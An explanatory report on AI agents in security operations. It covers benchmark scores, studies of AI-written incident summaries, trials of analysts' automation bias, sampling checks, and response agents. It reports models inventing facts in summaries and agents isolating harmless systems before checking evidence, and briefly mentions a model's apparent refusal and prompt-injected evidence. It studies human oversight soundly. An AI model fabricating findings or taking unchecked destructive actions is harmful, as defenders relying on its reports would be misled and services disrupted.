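An answer without the tool calls it needed gets at most 6 points out of 10, even if it happens to be right.

This rule matters because the hash Elastic chose for the planted malware belongs to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag on purpose so that people can test them. VirusTotal therefore returns the same verdict every time. But the hash is widely published, so a model could know it from training and give the right verdict without a lookup. A model might also recognise the file and call it harmless, which would be true but would count as wrong.

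In November 2026, Elastic published scores for more than 50 models. The table shows seven of them. "Requested actions" covers cases where the analyst asks for a specific step, such as a hash lookup.

| Model | Alert analysis | Requested actions | Several steps in order | Attack narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6.8 |
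| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 9 | 6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Nearly all current models do well when the analyst explicitly asks for a lookup. Scores vary more when the model has to decide what to check. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models in other fields, scored 4 for alert analysis, and Elastic advises against using a model for any task on which it scores 5 or less. A low score can also come from a wrong verdict or a poor choice of tools, so the scores don't measure how often models fabricate information. Each of the first three scores is based on only three requests.

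The last column shows scores for written accounts of attacks. Each model receives about 95 alerts from eight separate intrusions and has to describe all eight without any tools. Weaker models leave some out or merge two intrusions into one. Claude Fable 5.1 did well on the other tasks, so its zero here probably means that it refused or failed to produce a usable answer.

Elastic has a commercial interest in good results for its own agent, but it is less clear that it benefits from any particular company's model ranking first. Its method is sound, and a customer can copy it. The automatic screenshots at the university SOC in Florida serve the same purpose.

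### Google's test of incident summaries

The most thorough study of AI-written incident summaries, by Kramer and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. It ran from July to December 2024 and tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that Google has since withdrawn. The researchers recruited 18 of Google's security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. They selected 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. For each incident, they gave the model everything in the ticket except the final summary and had it write its own.

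In the first experiment, 15 analysts read tickets and compared two unlabelled summaries of each incident, one written by the model and one by the person who had handled the case. They preferred the human's summary in 61% of 211 comparisons and the model's in 39%. They also explained each choice, and the researchers sorted the explanations by type of problem.

| Type of incident | Comparisons | Analyst preferred the human summary | AI summary omitted something important | AI summary had a factual error |
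|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 43 | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 43 | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Exposed credentials | 42 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malware | 42 | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 41 | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 211 | 61% | 35% | 42% |

Some of the factual errors were invented details. One summary said that the owner of a hacked project was working to improve security, which the ticket didn't mention. Other errors misrepresented true details. One summary gave the incident's code name as the malware's name. Another implied that the security tools had blocked the malware before it could run, when its first stage had run and only the second had failed.

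Analysts found factual errors in the human summaries in only 4% of comparisons, so people were far more accurate than the AI, but they were not more thorough. Analysts praised the AI summary for including more relevant details in 41% of comparisons and criticised it for leaving something out in 35%. One human summary did not mention how the attacker had got in or that the attacker had created several accounts.

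The percentages don't directly measure the share of summaries that were faulty. With 50 incidents and 211 comparisons, each AI summary was compared about four times, so one bad summary could add four errors to the count. Analysts were also explaining a preference rather than listing every mistake, and may have missed some or left them out.

The instructions probably caused some of the problems. The team told the model to write two or three sentences for a junior colleague and to avoid technical words, code and dates. Those rules would force any writer to leave things out, and they did the most harm in the malware cases, where technical details help show how serious the incident was. The model also had to state the current status or next steps. If the ticket gave neither, this requirement may have led the model to invent something plausible, such as an owner who was busy improving security.

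### What changed when analysts edited the drafts

In the second experiment, analysts wrote 67 summaries from scratch and edited 75 AI drafts. They corrected at least a few facts in 59% of the drafts. The median edit changed 27% of the text, but a quarter of the drafts needed almost no changes. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

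One draft made three errors in a few sentences. It called the two affected users employees when they were contractors. It said the investigators had identified one of them, when they had identified neither. It also said the team had closed the ticket because no action was needed, when the team had closed it for lack of data. A reader would conclude from the draft that nothing had happened, when the investigators didn't know whether anything had. A mistake like this would be especially serious in a notice to a regulator.

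Two analysts who hadn't taken part in the earlier experiments compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons and the human-only summaries in 11%, and rated the two equal in the rest. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because people wrote the original summaries during their normal work, while the analysts who edited the drafts were experienced, knew they were in a study and had a written list of what a good summary contains. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch under the same conditions.

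The edited drafts were also longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264, so they had room for more detail. The final test recorded which summary the two analysts preferred, not how many errors remained. The editors were less enthusiastic. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought working from a draft gave better summaries, five thought starting from scratch did, and three saw no difference.

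Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a current model, which would almost certainly make fewer errors. But models still draw unsupported conclusions. In August 2026, SANS published an analysis by one of Google's Gemma 4 models of files that attackers and bots had downloaded to honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attacks. The model called the high number of downloads a major concern and wrote that they indicated "successful actor persistence and data exfiltration attempts". This means that intruders had secured a way to return and had tried to steal data, but a file's arrival on a honeypot is not evidence of either.

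### Matching every indicator to a record

A team can catch many false indicators with ordinary software that looks for each one in the original records. The check has four steps:

1. The software finds every address, domain, hash and account name in the draft.
2. It puts them into a standard form. Analysts often write a dangerous address as "hxxp" or with brackets around the dots so that nobody clicks on it by accident, and the software has to undo this.
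3. It searches for the exact value in the logs and the saved results of tool calls.
4. It attaches the matching record to the draft, or flags the indicator if there is no match.

In the payroll clerk example, suppose the logs record the 03:12 sign-in from 203.0.113.57, the clerk's usual sign-ins from a home connection at 198.51.100.20, and a new rule that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address. An agent writes a summary with one correct statement and all four kinds of error.

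| What the draft says | Matching record | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder signed in from 203.0.113.57 | Sign-in log | Passes, correctly |
| The intruder used the domain payroll-login.example | None | Flagged (invented) |
| 203.0.113.75 tried two other accounts | None | Flagged (altered, as the last two digits are swapped) |
| The intruder also used 198.51.100.20 | Sign-in log | Passes, although it is the clerk's home connection |
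| Nothing about the forwarding rule | No search | Passes, although the intruder still receives the clerk's mail |

The check can't detect the wrong role because the address is in the log, and it can't detect the omission because it only examines what the draft contains. If the team acts on this summary, it may block the clerk and leave the intruder's forwarding rule in place.

The software has to compare whole values, since a plain text search for "sports.ca" would find it inside "24sports.ca" and approve the altered domain. An altered value can also match the wrong record by accident. This is practically impossible for a hash, but a company may well have machines at both 10.0.4.17 and 10.0.4.71. The records must also exclude the agent's own notes. Otherwise, if an agent saves an invented domain to the ticket, the software could find it there and approve it.

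A strict check would also reject some correct findings. About two-thirds of the indicators in the scripts that Kim and colleagues collected don't appear there in plain text, so an exact search would never find them. Ordinary software can solve this by decoding the scripts and saving the result as the record to check against. Kim and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-8B decoding tools of this kind and also trained it for the task. Together, the tools and training raised the share of its reported indicators that were correct from 31% to 48%.

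Better still, the model needn't write the indicators at all. *Uncovering Reliable Indicators* (Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2025) used pattern-matching software to copy every possible indicator from a threat report, and used the model only to label each one as malicious or harmless. The model then can't change a hash, provided that the software also inserts the value into the final text, but it can still apply the wrong label. Pattern matching alone isn't enough, because at least three-quarters of what three such programs picked out from the malicious scripts was wrong.

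Software can catch wrong roles when there is a reference list to compare with. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model cited T1556.004, a real code from MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, but gave it the name of a different technique. A program could look up the code and correct the name. Chen and colleagues' own system also checks indicators against VirusTotal, which might have shown that the commit ID was not a known malicious file. But VirusTotal may also lack an entry for brand-new malware, so a missing entry doesn't prove that an indicator is false.

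To catch omissions, a team can require every summary to state how the intruder got in, what they left behind, what data they reached and what remains unknown. An empty field would show that something is missing. The payroll summary could still pass if the agent wrote "nothing found" for what the intruder left behind, so the software would also have to check that the agent had searched for forwarding rules.

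An indicator check would have missed almost all the errors Google's analysts described, because the false statements contained no indicators. For example, "The owner is working to improve security" includes no address or hash to look up. Kramer and colleagues suggest tying each finding to a statement an analyst recorded in the ticket. A person or another model then has to judge whether the statement supports the finding, which is much harder than comparing two strings. The ticket may also be wrong, because analysts write down theories as they work, and a summary can include one they later abandoned.

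### Are there public cases?

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a named organisation issuing a false incident finding written by a language model. *LLMs in Security Research* (2026), from the German antivirus company G DATA, describes the closest case. G DATA received a file that its products hadn't detected, along with a link to an article that described the file as malware. Its analysts found that the file was clean.

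The article gave no file hash, so the analysts couldn't tell whether its writer had examined the same file. It listed the IDs of some browser extensions, but those IDs now led to different files. The article may have been wrong, or it may have correctly described another file. The wording sounded AI-generated to the analysts, but G DATA, which withholds the names of everyone involved, concedes that this is poor evidence, and nobody has shown that a model wrote the article.

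In *From Hallucinations to Reality*, a conference talk based on work at the University of Illinois, Goyal (2025) promised examples of AI tools that had hallucinated attack paths. The published summary doesn't name any products or incidents or give an error rate. Goyal was also presenting an alternative to these tools.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Companies rarely publish their incident reports, and a company that corrects a false finding has little reason to announce that a model wrote it. False reports of software flaws are more visible because they go to outside companies. According to G DATA, some software makers now receive AI-generated reports in bulk, and this has ended some programmes that pay people for finding flaws. G DATA asks researchers to include the hash of every file they examine where possible, so that others can check the finding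 against the same file.

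## Do people who check the agent catch its mistakes?

People who review an agent's verdicts catch some of its mistakes, but they are more likely to miss an attack if they have seen the agent call it harmless. In a randomised trial by Microsoft, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict on a malicious email missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. More than half of the teams that use AI in the security operations centre require a person to review every verdict.

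Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. An analyst who disables a payroll clerk's account because an agent wrongly reported an intruder makes an error of commission, and the clerk will soon complain. If the agent doesn't flag a real intruder and the analyst misses it too, nobody will complain until the intruder does damage.

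### A trial with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts the emails employees report as suspicious. Bono, who also led Microsoft's studies of Copilot in live operations, recruited 167 outside security analysts. Each of them judged 25 real emails as malicious or harmless, using a folder with the email's text, its links and screenshots of the pages they led to. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

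- The 52 analysts in the control group got the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue.
- The other 59 got the emails in the agent's order, but without its verdicts or any mention of AI.

The emails came from a set of 93, of which experts judged 11 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create the errors. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached an explanation suited to a harmless email of the same kind. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the explanation for a genuine one. Bono made sure that nothing in the explanation obviously contradicted the email. Bono created ten missed attacks this way, and five false alarms by doing the reverse.

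Each queue contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, and two planted errors, a malicious email marked "harmless" and a harmless one marked "malicious". The agent therefore appeared to have 80% recall and 80% precision, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "harmless" about 95%, which was true of their queue. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

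### Where the gains come from

Bono's main results are that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and had an F1 score 77% higher (0.93 against 0.53). Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts read only the emails it flags. Nobody in the trial worked this way, so Bono calculated the figures by combining the analysts' results on flagged emails with the agent's results on the rest.

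With 80% precision and recall, the productivity gain falls to 5.0 times and the F1 gain to 48%. If 20% of the emails are malicious instead of 12%, the productivity gain falls further, to 3.1 times.

Across these scenarios, 78% to 87% of the productivity gain comes from closing emails unread when the agent labels them harmless. When 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst who reads everything reads about seven harmless emails for each attack, and the agent removes nearly all of the harmless ones. The verdicts and explanations account for the rest of the gain.

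### What the analysts got wrong

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers, verdict shown | Wrong answers, control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Each analyst judged one planted missed attack, so the last row corresponds to about 26 of 56 analysts with the verdict and 9 of 52 without it.

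Seeing a "harmless" verdict made analysts more willing to call an email harmless, whether or not the agent was right. Analysts who saw the verdict flagged 54% of these attacks, compared with 83% in the control group, and 14% of the harmless emails, compared with 35%. The verdict doesn't seem to have helped them tell attacks from harmless emails, since the gap between the two rates was 40 points with the verdict and 48 without it.

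Much of this deference was reasonable. Suppose the agent calls 100 emails harmless and five of them are malicious. An unaided analyst would flag about four of the five, but also about 33 of the 95 harmless ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right. The analyst would score higher in the trial by trusting the agent. Flagging those emails makes sense only if a missed attack does more harm than about eight false alarms, which could easily be the case in a real SOC.

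The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts who saw the verdicts reached the missed attack only after the flagged emails, among 19 harmless ones, when they may have been less alert. The third group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its error rates could show how much the order mattered, but Bono doesn't report them.

Analysts given a wrong "malicious" verdict made errors 6 points more often than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept these verdicts without checking them. That may be right, since they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But each analyst saw only one such email, and by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more. About half of the control group also called these emails malicious,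 so the emails must have looked suspicious even without the agent's verdict.

### Should the agent close emails that nobody has read?

Bono infers that the agent should close emails it judges "harmless" without review, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts and reading the emails takes time. Given 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them malicious, an agent with 80% recall and precision would flag 96 attacks and 24 harmless emails. It would close the other 880, including 24 attacks that nobody would see. The table applies the trial's error rates to four ways of working.

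| Way of working | Emails people read | Attacks found (of 120) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1,000 | 95 | about 310 |
| Read only what the agent flags | 120 | 84 | 13 |
| Read everything with the verdicts shown | 1,000 | 97 | about 130 |
| Read everything, with "harmless" verdicts hidden | 1,000 | 104 | about 310 |

Having analysts read only the emails the agent flags saves a lot of work but misses 36 attacks, compared with 25 for analysts working alone. The agent wrongly closes 24 of the 36, and analysts dismiss the other 12 after the agent flags them. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models the same kind of loss. If analysts recognise 90% of real attacks, having them review every alert cuts false alarms about twentyfold but lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5%.

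Recall was 79% in the control group and 70% with the 80% agent. Bono reports no statistically significant difference and concludes that the agent raised productivity without reducing protection. But a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss. Bono asked whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, recall with the agent was an estimated 4 points lower. Because analysts confirmed 88% of the attacks the agent flagged, the agent needs a recall of about 90% for the combination to match people working alone (0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79).

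Matching the performance of people working alone is also a fairly low standard. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 participants labelled 25.3% of phishing emails as legitimate.

Bono is right that full review takes a lot of time. At the trial's pace of nearly two minutes per email, analysts would take about 26 hours to read the 880 closed emails, and would find 13 more attacks if they were shown the agent's verdicts. Real missed attacks may also be harder to recognise than the planted ones, which all came from emails the agent had classified correctly. Still, analysts who saw the verdict caught more than half of the planted misses, and the control group caught 83%. The trial supports changing how people review "harmless" verdicts more than it supports ending the review.

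Microsoft designed the product so that people don't have to review the alerts it closes. It says the agent, which became generally available in late 2025, resolves false alarms and escalates only malicious cases. It also says that in most organisations, more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms. In a feature still in preview, the agent can also close identity alerts, including those for suspicious inbox rules such as the one that forwarded the payroll clerk's mail. The trial tested only emails, so its results may not apply to identity alerts.

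Microsoft's description of the agent's performance page lists daily activity, time to triage and computing cost, but no miss rate. In guidance for the preview release, Microsoft told customers to review the agent's decisions before acting on them, and said they can easily reverse a change to an alert's status.

### Other experiments with security tasks

Most other experiments are smaller and use students or other non-experts. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 non-experts look for phishing emails or network intrusions with help from Llama 2 or GPT-4, both now old. Participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 28 cases, ignored good advice in 14, and abandoned a right answer after bad advice in eight. In the phishing task, confident wording predicted whether they followed the model. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions,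 but not for everyone* (2025) reports that master's students did better on routine tasks with a model but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on hard ones.

Early experience with a tool may also affect how readily people accept its advice. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports that in a simulated SOC, some participants began accepting advice almost automatically after it was correct early on, while others stayed sceptical after early errors. This is plausible, but the paper also reports that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it's unclear how their early experience could have differed.

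Experience probably reduces automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

People can also trust AI too little. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 125 participants, mostly students, chose between fixes for software flaws. Some dropped their chosen fix when they learned that a language model had written it, regardless of its technical merit. In a SOC, one analyst could therefore accept everything the agent produces while another redoes all its work.

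### Judging first and seeing the verdict afterwards

Asking people to decide before they see a machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. In triage, the software would show the alert and the logs, record the analyst's verdict and only then reveal the agent's. A second analyst could settle disagreements. The team would have to mix alerts the agent closed with alerts it flagged, because an analyst reviewing only closed alerts already knows what the agent decided.

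Some people will still switch to the wrong answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer to a reasoning puzzle differed from the AI's. The least confident participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%. A junior analyst reading an unfamiliar log may well be unsure. The software keeps each analyst's first answer, so the team can later count how often analysts switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one.

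### Evidence the reviewer can check

An AI's explanations don't reliably help reviewers. They can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it mainly when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation in a triage exercise with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students.

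| Explanation shown | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence score with an optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 |

Participants read the written rationales fastest, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The study was small and doesn't give separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, so it's only indirect evidence about whether people catch its mistakes.

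Microsoft's agent also writes its explanations in prose. In one published example, it called an email harmless because the analysis "found no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware". A reviewer can't check that sentence without redoing the investigation. If the agent had to give the address each link leads to and the record showing who owns it, the reviewer could compare them with the email in seconds. The explanations were so general that Bono could reuse them for other emails, which would have been much harder if they had included specific evidence.

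A "harmless" verdict often rests on searches that found nothing, so the agent should also list those searches.

### Checking a random sample

A team that can't review every closed alert can review a random sample. *AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes such a system at the Swiss security company InfoGuard. Each week, software selects cases at random, with a higher quota for critical ones, and reviewers work through a mandatory checklist. Errors are divided into three classes, and the worst, which includes missed serious incidents, has the lowest tolerance. The system follows a sampling standard in which repeated failures lead to larger samples. Bono's results suggest that hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers would help, but Bortoluzzi doesn't mention doing so.

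Checking a small sample of an agent's decisions finds few of its mistakes. In 2021, Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* recommended checking 20 of about 500 daily alerts. If 24 of every 880 closed emails are attacks, a sample of 20 has a 42% chance of containing at least one. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the chance of finding at least one attack is about 37% when the agent's verdict is hidden from them and 26% when it is shown.

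*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies a statistical rule to work that skips human review. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below some limit, a team divides 3 by that limit to get the approximate number of checks it needs, all of which must find no errors. For a limit of 1%, that means 300 checks by a reviewer who never misses an attack. If reviewers catch 83% of attacks, the team needs about 360 checks, and if they catch 54%, about 560. When only one closed alert in 10,000 is an attack, random sampling is impractical because the team would need about 30,000 checks.

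Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. The security vendor Intezer has its analysts check a random 5% of all alerts, and *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) gives a margin of error below 2%. When attacks are rare, readers can infer little from that margin about how many the agent missed.

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for evidence. In elusion testing, which the law firm Sidley describes, they review a random sample of the documents they discarded. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall. The same would happen in the example of 1,000 emails, because a sample of the agent's closures would not include the 12 attacks that analysts dismissed themselves. The team should therefore also sample the alerts that people closed.

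For rare attacks, a team could plant its own test cases, much as Bono did. It could add recorded attacks to the queue and count how many the agent closes, then attach wrong "harmless" verdicts to other recorded attacks and count how many the reviewers catch. Because the team would know the right answer in every case, it could test both the agent and the reviewers without waiting for a real intrusion.

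## Can an agent be trusted to choose or carry out the response?

An agent can help a team plan its response, but current evidence doesn't support letting one take costly or irreversible steps alone. In a simulation from early 2026, four leading models contained the real threat when they acted, but they often also cut off something harmless. Researchers have built planners that filter out many useless proposals and have proved limits on some kinds of error, but the proofs rely on assumptions that may not hold in a real incident.

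### What a wrong action costs

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, treats a false alarm as wasted analyst time that "causes no direct security harm". That is reasonable when the agent only gives a verdict. If the agent can also disconnect machines, a false alarm may take an order server offline and stop sales until somebody notices. A response can also destroy evidence. Restarting a server clears its memory, and wiping a disk removes the traces that show how the intruder got in. But waiting is risky too, since ransomware can spread to other machines within minutes.

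Conventional automation carries the same risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that software running fixed response playbooks may, if badly configured, misclassify normal behaviour as an incident, isolate the system and disrupt services. The guidance recommends involving engineers, developers and legal or compliance experts as well as security staff, and says such platforms are usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team. An agent may also take steps that nobody planned for, which a fixed playbook cannot do.

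A team can compare its options by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. In an example with invented figures, an alert has a 20% chance of being a real attack. The team can contain the suspected attack now, check for 30 minutes and contain it only if it is real, or do nothing. An attack that nobody stops costs $100,000 if it involves the payroll clerk's account and $1 million if it involves the order server. The example assumes that the check is always right and that containment stops all further damage.

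| Situation | Cost of containment | Damage in 30 minutes if real | Expected loss: contain now | Expected loss: check first | Expected loss: do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's account | $500 | $10,000 | $500 | $2,100 | $20,000 |
| Order server, slow intruder | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 |
| Order server, fast ransomware | $50,000 | $600,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 | $200,000 |

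At the same 20% probability of an attack, the team should disable the account at once but check before cutting off the server, unless the attack is spreading fast. Acting at once is better when the probability of an attack exceeds C ÷ (C + W), where C is the harm done by containment and W is the damage done by the attack while the team checks. This threshold is about 5% for the account, 33% for the server with a slow intruder and 8% for the server with ransomware.

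The calculation is reliable only if the probability is accurate. An agent that is 90% sure when the true chance is 20% would cut off the server in the slow case, even though the expected cost is $20,000 higher than that of checking first.

### Agents that act too soon

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave models control of containment in a simulated intrusion. A second language model plays the attacker, who sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine and tries to take data. The attack continues while the agent investigates. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, and it can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. Each model played 40 episodes.

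| Model | Episodes in which it contained anything | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, as a share of episodes in which it acted | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |

An episode counts as wrong if it includes even one mistaken action, but most individual actions were correct, with roughly four wrong for every ten right. However, the models had looked up reliable evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions.

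Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it waited longer and made a wrong containment in fewer episodes. But the fourth column shows that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did act, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. Its total was lower mostly because it didn't act in 15 episodes, all of which contained a real attack. The scoring didn't penalise a model for leaving an attack uncontained, so the results can't show which model would have done the least damage overall.

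The instructions listed all the containment tools, with an example of each, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Some of the evidence contained instructions planted by the attacker. Barnes did not have human analysts play the same episodes for comparison. All four models are now well behind the best ones.

A simulation can't show how often agents contain the wrong thing in real companies. Public reports would be a poor guide too, because a company whose agent wrongly shuts down a server may record the shutdown as an ordinary outage.

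### A planner that looks ahead

A model may choose better if it has to consider what would follow from each action. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, presented such a method at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. It writes a response plan for a person to carry out, and works as follows:

1. The researchers tune a fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, on 68,000 examples of incidents with suitable responses. The model has 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 671 billion in the full DeepSeek-R1.
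2. When an incident occurs, the software takes indicators from the logs and looks them up in a threat database. Without this step, a model trained on data up to 2020 might answer an attack on a flaw found in 2021 with "isolate host". With it, the model can propose a fix for that flaw.
3. The model proposes three candidate actions.
4. For each candidate, the model simulates the rest of the response three times, predicting the result of each step and choosing the next one until the incident is over.
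5. The software picks the candidate with the shortest average predicted recovery time. The model then predicts the new situation, and the process repeats from step 3.

The model tracks progress with six numbers between 0 and 1, for containing the attack, assessing its scope, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, hardening the system and restoring services. Recovery is complete when all six reach 1, and the recovery time is the total time of the actions taken. In the paper's example, containment and assessment take 1 minute, copying disks for evidence takes 120, removing the attacker and hardening the system take 25, and restoring services takes 5, for a total of 151 minutes.

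One test incident involves ransomware on an old Windows server. The correct plan is to disconnect the server and block the attacker's address, look for other machines contacting that address, copy the disk, wipe it, upgrade the operating system and restore the data from a backup. The order matters because wiping the disk before copying it would destroy the evidence.

Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* wrongly describes the training examples as historical incidents. The researchers made 500 of them by attacking their own test network of 64 machines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 generated the rest from those. Even before tuning, the model nearly always chose the right type of action, such as containment. Tuning mainly taught it to write actions in the style of the training examples, which raised its match with the expected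 answer from 16% to 89%.

### What the researchers proved

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it makes no progress towards recovery. Patching a flaw that the server doesn't have is an example. If J(s) is the expected time to recovery from state s, an action is hallucinated when J(current state) − E[J(next state)] = 0, where E is the average over possible outcomes. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which covers any statement that the evidence doesn't support.

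Read literally, the definition also excludes harmful actions from those it counts as hallucinated. For example, shutting down an uninvolved server lengthens the recovery, so the difference is negative, not zero. The researchers corrected this in their next paper, which defines an action as hallucinated if it fails to reduce the expected time left until recovery.

The proof has two parts. One concerns the chance that all the candidates are hallucinated, in which case no method of choosing among them can help. The researchers have the model generate L actions and count the share that are hallucinated, ĥ. The true rate h may be higher, but a standard inequality limits the chance that it is higher by ε or more:

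P(h ≥ ĥ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

Suppose 30 of 100 test actions are hallucinated. With a margin of 15 percentage points, the right-hand side is e^(−4.5), or about 1%, so the team can be about 99% confident that the true rate is below 45%. If each of three candidates is hallucinated independently at that rate, the chance that all three are hallucinated is 0.45³, or about 9%. With ten candidates, the chance falls to about 0.03%. The researchers' own check used only 30 actions, so 99% confidence requires a margin of about 28 points.

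Independence is a strong assumption because some incidents are harder than others. If a model is always wrong about one incident in ten and never wrong about the rest, its overall error rate is 10%, so the formula gives a 0.1% chance that three candidates are all wrong. But all three will be wrong in 10% of incidents, and generating more candidates won't help.

The other part says when the look-ahead will pick a useful action, provided that at least one candidate is useful. The condition is

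δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

where δ is the smallest amount of time that a useful action saves, and η measures how far the model's predictions differ from what would really happen, on a scale from 0 to 2. ‖J‖ and ‖J̃‖ are the longest true and predicted recovery times from any state. If both are 13 actions and a useful action saves at least one, η must be below about 0.003. In other words, the model must predict the results of its actions almost perfectly.

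The planner may still choose well when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But a team could rarely show that the condition holds. Hammar and colleagues concede that δ and η are probably unknown in practice and suggest estimating them from past incidents.

### How much faster was the recovery?

The researchers tested the method on logs from 25 incidents in four public data sets, plus five false alarms. They measured recovery time in actions, not minutes. Each action counted as one, or as two if it included unnecessary steps.

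| Method | Average recovery time | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned 14-billion-parameter model with look-ahead | 13.46 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

The paper's headline figure, up to 22% shorter recovery, comes from the comparison with o3. The improvement was 17% over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three large models. Newer models now outperform all three.

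The advantage also varied a lot between data sets. On one, o3 did slightly better than the new method (12.71 against 12.78). The method's lead over the next-best model was largest (12.41 against 16.71) on a data set that Hammar had helped to create. The researchers had also run three of the attacks in that data set to produce training examples, so the result may be a poor guide to how the method handles unfamiliar attacks.

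Without the look-ahead, the tuned model needed 20.87 units, more than any of the large models. Removing the tuning instead raised the figure to 25.68, while removing the threat database raised it only to 14.68. A large model with the same look-ahead might do better than the tuned model. The look-ahead takes computing time at every step, which could be a problem when ransomware is spreading, although running the simulations in parallel shortens the wait.

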